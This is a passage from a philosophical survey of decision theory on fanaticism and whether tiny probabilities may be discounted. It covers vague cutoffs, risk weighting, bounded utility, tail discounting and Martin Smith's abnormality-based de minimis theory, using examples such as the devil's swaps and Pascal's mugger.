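*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) treats the continuum argument like a sorites paradox. Taking one grain of sand from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, but taking enough of them does, and nobody concludes that a single grain is a heap. Barrett accepts that a large enough payoff can make up for a slight drop in probability, provided that the lower probability isn't negligible. Fanaticism follows only if no slight drop ever turns a non-negligible probability into a negligible one. As with the grains, each instance of this claim looks true, but they can't all be true.

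Thomas (2021), in *Are spectrum arguments defused by vagueness?*, reaches a similar view of a wider family of arguments. He holds that they differ formally from sorites arguments but that at least some of them arise from vagueness. Vagueness would explain why each of the devil's swaps looks good but the whole series looks terrible. It also answers Nicolaus Bernoulli's complaint about 1/99 and 1/100, because when a boundary is vague, no step between such close probabilities seems to make the difference.

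Wilkinson makes a related argument against Smith's claim that practical norms must tolerate small errors. If we may ignore chances below $\varepsilon$, the same tolerance should let us ignore chances below $2\varepsilon$, then $3\varepsilon$, and eventually chances of any size. But this is also a sorites argument, so someone who accepts Barrett's answer to the continuum argument can give the same answer here.

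Making the cutoff vague doesn't change what you should do with the deals clearly above it, though. Suppose chances of 1 in 10,000 clearly matter and chances below 1 in a million clearly don't. Deals 9,206 to 13,808 are then borderline, and you can stop at any of them without definitely making a mistake. But by Barrett's own principle the first 9,205 swaps are all improvements, so you should still give up a sure year of life for a gamble with a 99.99 percent chance of dying tonight.

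Being unsure where the cutoff lies is another way to soften it. Suppose a woman is 99 percent confident in Buffon's cutoff and 1 percent confident in Monton's, and weights their valuations accordingly. Deal 9,206 has value only under Monton's cutoff, so it is worth about a tenth as much to her as deal 9,205, and she refuses it. She also refuses deal 9,207, which is worth slightly less than deal 9,205. But deal 9,208 is worth ten times as much as deal 9,205, so she would skip ahead to it and carry on to deal 35,214. Her uncertainty means she needs a larger payoff to go past Buffon's cutoff, but once the payoffs are large enough, only the lowest cutoff she takes seriously affects her choice.

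If she also gives some credence to there being no cutoff, she never stops. Beckstead and Thomas argue more generally that anyone who has any credence in fanaticism and handles uncertainty about value by maximizing expected utility must be fanatical. She could avoid this by acting only on the cutoff she finds most likely, but then she has a sharp cutoff again.

### Letting the weight fall gradually

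Perhaps the mistake is to give a probability either full weight or none. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory replaces the probability $p$ of a prize with a weight $r(p)$, which can shrink much faster than $p$ does. The value of a chance $p$ of getting $y$, and otherwise nothing, is then

$$r(p)\,u(y)$$

A very steep weight, such as $r(p) = 10^{\,1 - 1/p}$, gives a sure thing a weight of 1, a one-in-ten chance $10^{-9}$, and a 1 in 10,000 chance $10^{-9{,}999}$. With this weight, you would stop at deal 6,904, when your chance of living is about 1 in 1,000. But the devil can keep you going by raising his offers faster. Between deals 9,205 and 9,206, the weight falls by a factor of about ten billion, so an offer of slightly more than ten billion times as many years would make up for the drop.

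Beckstead and Thomas show that if utility has no upper limit and a probability $p$ gets any positive weight $r(p)$, then a chance $p$ of a large enough payoff $y$ beats any sure payoff $x$. The payoff is large enough when $u(y)$ is greater than $u(x)/r(p)$. Avoiding fanaticism with unbounded utility therefore requires giving some positive probabilities either zero weight or an infinitesimal weight, which is smaller than every positive real number and so can only break ties.

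The weight could still fall to zero without a jump. Suppose it is zero for probabilities up to 1/10,000 and then rises in a straight line to 1. This removes one oddity of a sharp cutoff, because crossing the line now changes a gamble's value only slightly. A 1 in 9,999 chance of a billion dollars, worth about 100,000 dollars under naive discounting, is now worth only about 10 dollars. When payoffs can grow without limit, however, a large enough payoff can make up for any weight above zero. You would still accept deal 9,205 and refuse deal 9,206, whatever the devil added to it. Beckstead and Thomas remark that smoothing the weights near the threshold would make no difference to their arguments.

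### Is bounded utility any better?

Discounters can use the trilemma to reply that refusing a vast gain because of a slight drop in probability is not a problem specific to the cutoff. Every transitive theory that avoids fanaticism is timid in this way, including expected utility theory with a bounded utility function, which many economists accept.

The table compares the rules on the devil's original offers, with utility equal to the number of years except in the last row.

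| Rule | Last deal you accept | Chance of living |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, no bound | all 50,000 | less than 1 in $10^{21}$ |
| Cutoff of 1 in 2 quadrillion | 35,214 | about 1 in 2 quadrillion |
| Cutoff of 1/10,000 | 9,205 | 1 in 9,993 |
| Steep weight $10^{\,1-1/p}$ | 6,904 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Bounded utility $x/(x+100)$ | 5 | 99.5 percent |

Bounded utility is timid, since no number of years would make you accept the lower chance in deal 6. But deal 5 has an expected utility of 0.99402 and deal 6 has 0.99392, so the deal you turn down is almost as good, whereas Buffon's man goes from $10^{9{,}201}$ years to nothing. Beckstead and Thomas call this feature of cutoffs threshold timidity, and note that the other timid theories they consider don't share it. With bounded utility, you refuse because you already have nearly all the value you could get, not because the probability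 has fallen below a cutoff. The reply therefore shows that discounters aren't alone in refusing a deal, but it doesn't justify how abruptly they do so.

The 100 in the bounded curve is arbitrary too. Changing it to a million moves the stopping point from deal 5 to deal 9, where you still have a 99 percent chance of living. This is much less worrying than the choice between Buffon's cutoff and Monton's, whose stopping points are 26,009 deals apart.

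Bounded utility does worse than discounting in another case. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss that gives $10^{10}$ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. You can increase the prize to $10^{80}$ years by accepting one more second of misery on tails. If the utility of $10^{10}$ years is already close enough to the upper limit, bounded utility implies that you should refuse. Discounters accept, because the probability of each side is far above any sensible cutoff.

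Barrett imagines a choice between research with a 90 percent chance of producing $10^{27}$ happy lives and a charity that will certainly save a thousand lives. If the world already contains enough good to be near the upper limit on utility, bounded utility can favour the charity. Bounding utility limits the value of enormous payoffs even when they are likely, whereas the original complaint was only about unlikely ones. So the choice between discounting and bounding utility depends partly on whether one minds a strange verdict near the probability cutoff more than strange verdicts about very large goods at ordinary probabilities.

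### Barrett and Tarsney reject fanaticism without a sharp line

Barrett defends discounting with a vague cutoff because he finds the alternative, fanaticism, so implausible that only very strong arguments could justify it, and he thinks its defenders don't have them. Wilkinson distrusts Barrett's starting intuition because people are bad at thinking about small chances. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of catastrophic loss. Barrett answers that his conviction grows stronger on reflection. I find this only partly reassuring. Wilkinson's examples undermine confidence in any particular cutoff, though they don't make it reasonable to die tonight for a ticket that almost certainly won't work.

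Barrett also admits that vagueness doesn't solve every version of the problem. He leans towards discounting small chances of making a large difference to what one would otherwise have. Someone who does this compares each ticket the devil offers with the one she holds, and each swap looks good. At the end she compares her nearly worthless ticket with God's original one and pays to get it back, which leaves her worse off than if she had never traded. In defence, Barrett argues that fanatics can lose more. A fanatic values an unplayed St Petersburg game above every prize it could pay, so whatever she wins, she would give it up, along with any finite sum, to play again.

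Kowalczyk's forthcoming *Saving Fanaticism* gives an argument that doesn't use the long chain, so appealing to vagueness doesn't answer it. A rescue boat can head for a small island with one person on it, which it is certain to reach, or a large island with four, which it has a one-in-three chance of reaching. If nobody knows who is on which island, heading for the small island gives each of the five people a 3/15 chance of rescue, and heading for the large one gives each of them 4/15. The large island is therefore the better choice for everyone, and it should remain the better choice if we learn who is on which island. The same reasoning works for any chance of reaching the large island, however tiny, if enough people are there. A discounter who disagrees must either deny that an option is better when it gives everyone a better chance of survival, or hold that it matters which people are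 on which island.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, gives opponents of fanaticism a weaker claim to defend. He treats fanaticism as a requirement of rationality and anti-fanaticism as the opposite requirement, to prefer the sure good in some cases. The weaker claim, permissivism, denies both requirements, and Tarsney favours a version that lets a person have no preference either way.

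He argues that anti-fanaticism leads to circular preferences if we apply it to any small change in probability. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely states, and you will live for 10,001 happy days in each. You are offered an extra day in every state except the first, where you would lose 10,000 days. If you ignore changes of 1/10,000 in probability, you accept. You then accept the same offer for the second state, the third, and so on through the last. In every state you have now gained 9,999 days and lost 10,000, so you will certainly live one day less than if you had refused every offer.

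A person with incomplete preferences can avoid this. Her only initial preference is for the original 10,001 days over the final 10,000, and she treats each choice as settling another preference. By the last offer, her choices have committed her to ranking what she holds at least as high as the original, so she must refuse it. Until then, she can behave just like someone who ignores small changes.

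Tarsney doesn't reply to the continuum argument, because he leaves the arguments for fanaticism to another occasion, but his view can be applied to it. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if the more probable payoff is sometimes *no worse* than any larger but slightly less probable one. That condition is met when a person can't rank them. So Tarsney's permissive agent is still timid if her preferences are transitive and not fanatical. At some swap she stops preferring the devil's next ticket, but she needn't think it worse than the one she has. Two people can rationally stop at different swaps, and neither has to claim that the chance she turned down was equivalent to zero.

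## 2020 to 2026: what the cutoff applies to, and attempts to derive it

The devil's tickets pay either a stated number of years or nothing, so it is clear which probability to compare with the cutoff. For most prospects, this is less clear. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that the devil offers ten happy years with probability 1/2. If "ten happy years" is a single outcome, its probability is far above any sensible cutoff and the offer is excellent. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each very unlikely. Someone who applies naive discounting to each way separately ignores them all, and so has no reason to accept.

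The individuation problem would remain even if everyone agreed on a cutoff, because a person can push a possibility below it by describing the possibility in more detail. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen divides the risk of a catastrophe by the hour. She cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, within a hundred years. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 26 million for any particular hour, such as 1 to 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055. A naive discounter who used Buffon's cutoff and considered each hour separately would ignore the risk in every hour of the century.

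Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, imagines that he wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. (He is not the Nicholas Smith who proposed Truncation.) One in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in the walls. Half of those have blue asbestos and half have brown, and the two are equally harmful. Suppose the cutoff is 1 in 15,000. If he lists blue dust and brown dust as separate outcomes, each has a chance of 1 in 20,000, so he ignores both and drills. If he lists asbestos dust as one outcome, its chance is 1 in 10,000 and he has to take it seriously. An expected utility maximizer gets the same answer from both lists.

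Preferring the more detailed list because it contains more information can leave naive discounting with nothing to evaluate. The drill will also release some exact quantity of plaster, wood or concrete, and a list that separates all the quantities puts every outcome below the cutoff, including the harmless ones. Smith also considers a relative cutoff, which ignores an outcome only if it is much less likely than some other outcome on the list. A relative cutoff never drops every outcome, but on a very detailed list all the outcomes may be about equally unlikely. It then drops none of them, and the result is the same as under expected utility.

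### Kosonen's repairs

Kosonen starts with the most natural way to fix the list: counting outcomes as the same if they have equal utility. This settles the asbestos case, because the two kinds of dust are equally bad. It fails for a dart thrown at a board on which every point gives a different utility. The chance of hitting any exact point is zero, so even the lowest cutoff rules out every outcome.

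Kosonen mentions the reply that such cases are rare in practice. But small differences in value are common, and they bring the problem back. If brown asbestos were very slightly worse than blue, the two would again count as separate outcomes, and Smith could drill. Likewise, every hour that humanity survives may add a little value to the world, so a catastrophe at one o'clock would have a different utility from one at two.

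Naive discounting also conflicts with statewise dominance. It treats a free ticket with a tiny chance of a million dollars as no better than a blank piece of paper, although the ticket can't turn out worse and might turn out better. Discounters can fix this case by using the ignored outcomes to break ties. Kosonen shows that the fix isn't enough, with these two prospects:

| | State 1 (49%) | State 2 (1%) | State 3 (1%) | State 4 (49%) |
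|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Prospect B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B pays 90 dollars more than A in state 2 and the same in every other state. To keep the numbers simple, let the cutoff be 3 percent and let each dollar be worth one unit of utility. A has a 1 percent chance of paying 100 dollars, and B has a 2 percent chance, so the rule ignores the 100-dollar prize in both. What remains of A is a 50 percent chance of 10 dollars out of a total of 99 percent, and what remains of B is a 49 percent chance out of 98:

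$$\frac{0.50}{0.99}\times 10 \approx 5.05 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.49}{0.98}\times 10 = 5$$

The rule ranks A above B, so there is no tie to break. Raising the prize in state 2 from 10 dollars to 100 made B worse under the rule, because that prize no longer counts.

A discounter could discard dominated options before discounting. Kosonen calls this ad hoc, and Beckstead and Thomas point out that it doesn't help when one prospect almost dominates another. If B paid $9.99 in state 1, it would no longer dominate A, and the discounter would again choose A, giving up $90 in one state to gain a cent in another.

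Another option is to ignore unlikely states of the world instead of unlikely outcomes. In the table, this means dropping states 2 and 3 from both prospects, which leaves a tie that B wins. But states need individuating too. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100 and the cutoff is 2 percent. Ticket X pays $1,000 on 1 or 2, ticket Y always pays $10, and ticket Z pays $1,000 on 1 and $1 otherwise. If we compare the tickets in pairs and lump together numbers that make no difference to the pair, we get a cycle:

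- X beats Y. The numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a 2 percent chance, which counts, so X is worth $20.
- Y beats Z. Only the number 1 favours Z, and its 1 percent chance is below the cutoff.
- Z beats X. The numbers 1 and 2 now have different results, so they form two states of 1 percent each. We ignore both, and Z pays $1 where X pays nothing.

Comparing all three tickets at once removes the cycle, but then Y comes out best, whereas X beats Y when Z isn't on offer.

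### Ignoring only the two ends

Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, considers ignoring unlikely possibilities only until their combined probability reaches the cutoff. He notes that this leaves open which ones to ignore first. Tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas formulated, settles this by ranking the outcomes from worst to best. An outcome is extreme if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the cutoff. The rule ignores extreme outcomes except to break ties, and maximizes expected utility over the rest.

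Suppose a lottery has 100,000 equally likely prizes of $1, $2 and so on up to $100,000, and the cutoff is 1/10,000. Each prize has a 1 in 100,000 chance, so naive discounting drops them all. Tail discounting instead applies the cutoff to the chance of winning a given prize or a better one. That chance is 9 in 100,000 for the ninth-best prize, which is below the cutoff, and 10 in 100,000 for the tenth-best, which is not. The rule therefore drops the nine best prizes and, by the same test from the bottom, the nine worst. The remaining 99,982 prizes average $50,000.50, the same as the whole lottery.

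Beckstead and Thomas also give a more precise version, which removes exactly the cutoff's worth of probability from each end. In the lottery, that removes the tenth prize from each end as well. In the asbestos case, with a cutoff of 1 in 15,000, it reduces the 1 in 10,000 chance of harmful dust to about 1 in 30,000, whether Smith lists one kind of dust or two. The devil's ten happy years keep nearly all their value too, because however finely we divide them, the versions are still next to each other in the ranking. Kosonen's prospects A and B come out equal, at about 5.11 each, so the tie-break correctly picks B.

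So tail discounting largely solves the individuation problem for outcomes, but someone still has to choose the cutoff. If the lottery's top prize were 10 trillion dollars, the lottery would still be worth $50,000.50 with Buffon's cutoff. With Condorcet's cutoff of 1/144,768, the simple version of the rule would drop no prizes, and the lottery would be worth about 100 million dollars. Someone also has to choose how to trim. Pruss takes half the cutoff off each end and replaces the extreme prizes with the nearest surviving prize instead of dropping them. In the original lottery, the five best prizes would each count as the sixth-best. He offers this as a precise theory "given the mysterious threshold".

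Tail discounting also violates Independence, the axiom of expected utility theory that if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when we mix both with the same chance of some third prospect. Kosonen's example uses a cutoff of 1 percent and the exact version of the rule. A woman would rather have nothing for sure than toss a coin to win one dollar or lose a million. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that she will face this choice, and otherwise she gets a dollar. If she plans to refuse the toss, she has a 98 percent chance of a dollar. If she plans to accept it, she has a 99 percent chance of a dollar and a 1 percent chance of losing a million. The rule removes the worst 1 percent, which contains the whole loss, so accepting is worth a dollar under the rule and refusing is worth 99 cents, however large the loss is.

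She therefore wants to commit herself to a toss that she would refuse if it came up. She knows she would back out, so her position is worth 99 cents to her. A seller offers to remove her option to back out for half a cent, and she pays. She could have had the same position for free by not backing out. Constructions like this, which lead a person step by step to a needless loss, are called money pumps.

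She could avoid the pump by sticking to her plan, but then she would have to toss the coin when she could walk away without losing anything. Kosonen says no reasonable view recommends that. Evaluating similar choices together, as Nicholas Smith and Monton suggest for repeated risks, doesn't help either, because she faces the toss at most once.

Tail discounting also faces an individuation problem. It is much less sensitive to how finely we describe the outcomes, but its advice still depends on when we apply the cutoff. Before the woman knows whether she will face the choice, the plan to accept carries a 1 in 100 risk of ruin. Once she knows she will face it, the risk is 1 in 2.

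### Cibinel's dilemma

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that the difficulty is general. Some lotteries have only unlikely outcomes, and intuitively we should not ignore any of those outcomes. A discounter therefore needs a procedure for telling them apart from the outcomes we may ignore, such as the mugger's prize. Cibinel argues that any such procedure will lead either to fanatical verdicts as bad as those of expected utility theory or to cyclic preferences.

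Tickets X, Y and Z are an example of a cycle. Kosonen points out that tail discounting can also lead to a fanatical verdict, because what counts as extreme depends on everything that might happen to a person. Suppose a woman thinks she has a 1 percent chance of going to heaven, and that heaven would be at least as good as a thousand quadrillion happy days. The mugger's prize is then no longer extreme for her. If she gives him a one-in-a-trillion chance of being honest, his offer is worth nearly a million happy days, and she should pay. A related rule in Kosonen's paper considers only gains and losses relative to the status quo. Under that rule she should refuse the mugger, but the rule sometimes requires preferring a stochastically dominated option.

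If Cibinel is right, someone who had found the perfect cutoff would still not have an acceptable rule for using it. Choosing the number then looks like the smaller of the discounter's problems. Discounters can also no longer hope that the best formulation of the rule will show where the cutoff belongs.

### Looking for the cutoff in ordinary risks

Professional risk managers also have to choose a threshold. In de minimis risk management, they analyse hazards above it and dismiss the rest. Martin Smith describes a common way of setting the threshold. To assess a new food additive, for example, they find the worst harm it could do to a person and ask how large a risk of comparable harm people already run in daily life. This is close to Buffon's method, and critics similarly object that everyday risks differ between times and places and that people don't always ignore them.

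Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) argue that no such threshold belongs in a normative theory of decision making. In their view, it will either require people to ignore risks they shouldn't ignore, even the sure death of a person, or be unusable by people with limited time and information. A threshold could miss a sure death if the death is individuated so finely by cause and moment that each possibility has a negligible probability. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren 2022) responds to Aven and Seif, who defend the principle as a useful perspective for handling risk in practice. The principle may well be useful in practice even if its threshold was picked arbitrarily, but discounters need a better justification for the threshold if it is to determine what is rational.

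### Looking for it in the limits of evidence

In *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, published by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that uses tail discounting in a tool for donors, Hayley Clatterbuck tries to base the cutoff on the limited precision of our evidence. With a ruler marked in centimetres, we can tell that a board is between 10 and 11 centimetres wide, but we can't reliably tell whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Our evidence about probabilities is limited in the same way. Forecasters may be able to tell a 10 percent chance of rain from a 30 percent chance, but perhaps not 11 percent from 12. Clatterbuck argues that we may treat two probabilities alike if our evidence can't distinguish them, so we may round 50.001 percent to 50 and, for the same reason, 0.001 percent to zero.

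She applies this to a mugger who promises a billion dollars. If you refuse him, a second mugger might come along and promise two billion. Whether you should pay the first mugger then depends on whether the second story is more than half as likely as the first, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell.

Clatterbuck's argument is a better answer to Nicolaus Bernoulli than most. The cutoff comes from something other than the chooser's preferences, and better evidence would lower it. The same principles of rational choice hold above and below the cutoff, and only our ability to apply them changes. But the argument covers only probabilities that we are unsure about. In the St Petersburg game we know the chance of every outcome exactly, and Clatterbuck leaves open whether we may ignore any of those outcomes.

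She also admits that some arbitrariness remains. If you are 75 percent confident that a probability is above the level at which it would change your decision, someone still has to decide whether that is uncertain enough to permit rounding down. She says the problem has been "pushed back", and counts this as some progress.

A harder question is why we should round down to zero and not up. If our evidence shows only that a probability is between zero and 1 in 900 million, it gives no reason to prefer the bottom of that range. Clatterbuck considers a missile whose chance of stopping a killer asteroid is somewhere in that range, and says this kind of case casts the most doubt on her view. She suggests choosing the higher figure, because wasting money on a missile is a much smaller mistake than losing the Earth.

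That seems right about the asteroid, but it makes rounding down depend on the stakes, which the mugger can always raise. Clatterbuck can reply that serious errors are possible on both sides when other muggers might appear, whereas the asteroid case has only one long shot, and it favours firing. This is a fairly good reason to refuse the mugger, but it works because unlikely possibilities favour opposite choices, and someone could accept it without having a cutoff.

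### Replacing improbability with abnormality

Martin Smith proposes that we stop using probability to decide what to ignore. Many people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, although the drive carries a slight risk of killing someone. They wouldn't get the painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery in which one ticket means death, however many blank tickets it contained. But with enough blanks, the lottery is less likely to kill than the drive, so any probability cutoff that lets us ignore the drive's risk also lets us ignore the lottery's.

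Smith thinks the two cases differ in what would need explaining. If the drive killed someone, something must have gone wrong, such as the brakes failing or the driver losing consciousness. If the marked ticket came up, nothing special would need explaining, because some ticket had to come up. He therefore ranks possibilities by abnormality, meaning how much explanation they would require given the evidence. The most normal possibilities have rank 0, the next most normal have rank 1, and so on. His rule is to ignore outcomes above some chosen rank and weigh the others by their ordinary probabilities.

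The rule has a clear advantage over probability cutoffs when we divide outcomes. "Blue or brown asbestos" can be more probable than either kind alone, but it can't be more normal than both. To explain it, one only has to explain whichever kind needs less explanation:

$$ab(O_1 \text{ or } O_2) = \min\{ab(O_1),\, ab(O_2)\}$$

If Smith has to take asbestos dust seriously, he has to take at least one kind of asbestos dust seriously, however he divides it. Dividing outcomes can still change the verdict by making one part ignorable, but he proves that further division makes no difference beyond a certain level of detail.

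The same formula causes trouble when risks add up. Suppose 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, which will collapse if any of them fails. Inspectors have tested each one, so any failure would be highly abnormal. By the formula, a collapse is just as abnormal as the failure of a single support, so the rule may let us ignore it. But if each support has a 1 percent chance of failing independently, the roof has an 18 percent chance of collapsing. Smith could make the threshold stricter for this case, but he concedes that doing so would look ad hoc without an independent reason. He leaves the problem open.

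He does not derive the threshold either. Someone has to decide which rank is abnormal enough to ignore, because the ranks only give an order. The number assigned to a brake failure depends on how many grades of abnormality come before it. But a step from one rank to the next is at least a difference in how much needs explaining, unlike the step from 1/99 to 1/100.

Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers three objections to the theory from Stefánsson and Lundgren. One is that it permits dominated choices, since it counts an action that is worse only in an ignored state as equally good. Smith says one could accept this, but he also offers to break ties by expected utility. The tie-break works better here than it did for Kosonen's prospects A and B, because Smith's theory ignores the same states for every action and so rescales all the actions alike.

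They also object that the theory lets people ignore risks they could cheaply treat, such as early Lyme disease without symptoms. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. A man with no symptoms and no known tick bite may reasonably ignore the disease when booking a holiday, but he might have to consider it if he discovered a bite. This reply is convincing about the holiday but doesn't fully answer the objection about cost. Under Smith's tie-break, the man would have to accept a free pill that prevented the disease, but he could still refuse one that cost a cent.

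Their last objection is that people shouldn't ignore very severe risks, such as high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in building materials. Smith answers that a high reading isn't abnormal just because average levels are low, although it would be abnormal if a thorough test had found no radiation. He accepts that his theory sometimes ignores extreme risks, and defends it with the example of a shopper choosing between two grocery shops. The road to one shop passes some diplomatic buildings, so there is a tiny chance that she will hit an envoy's car, wreck urgent negotiations and start a nuclear war. If she maximizes expected utility, she might have to choose her shop on the basis of that risk, but Smith thinks she is allowed to choose by price instead.

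Smith's theory lets people refuse a mugger, because the mugger's honesty would take a lot of explaining. But it doesn't let them ignore any outcome of a fair lottery, however unlikely, because all the tickets are equally normal. All sequences of tosses of a fair coin are equally normal too, so people can't ignore any of the prizes in the St Petersburg game, and its expected value is still infinite. If the devil ran his deals as fair draws from a barrel, someone who followed Smith's theory and valued each extra year equally would have to accept all 50,000.
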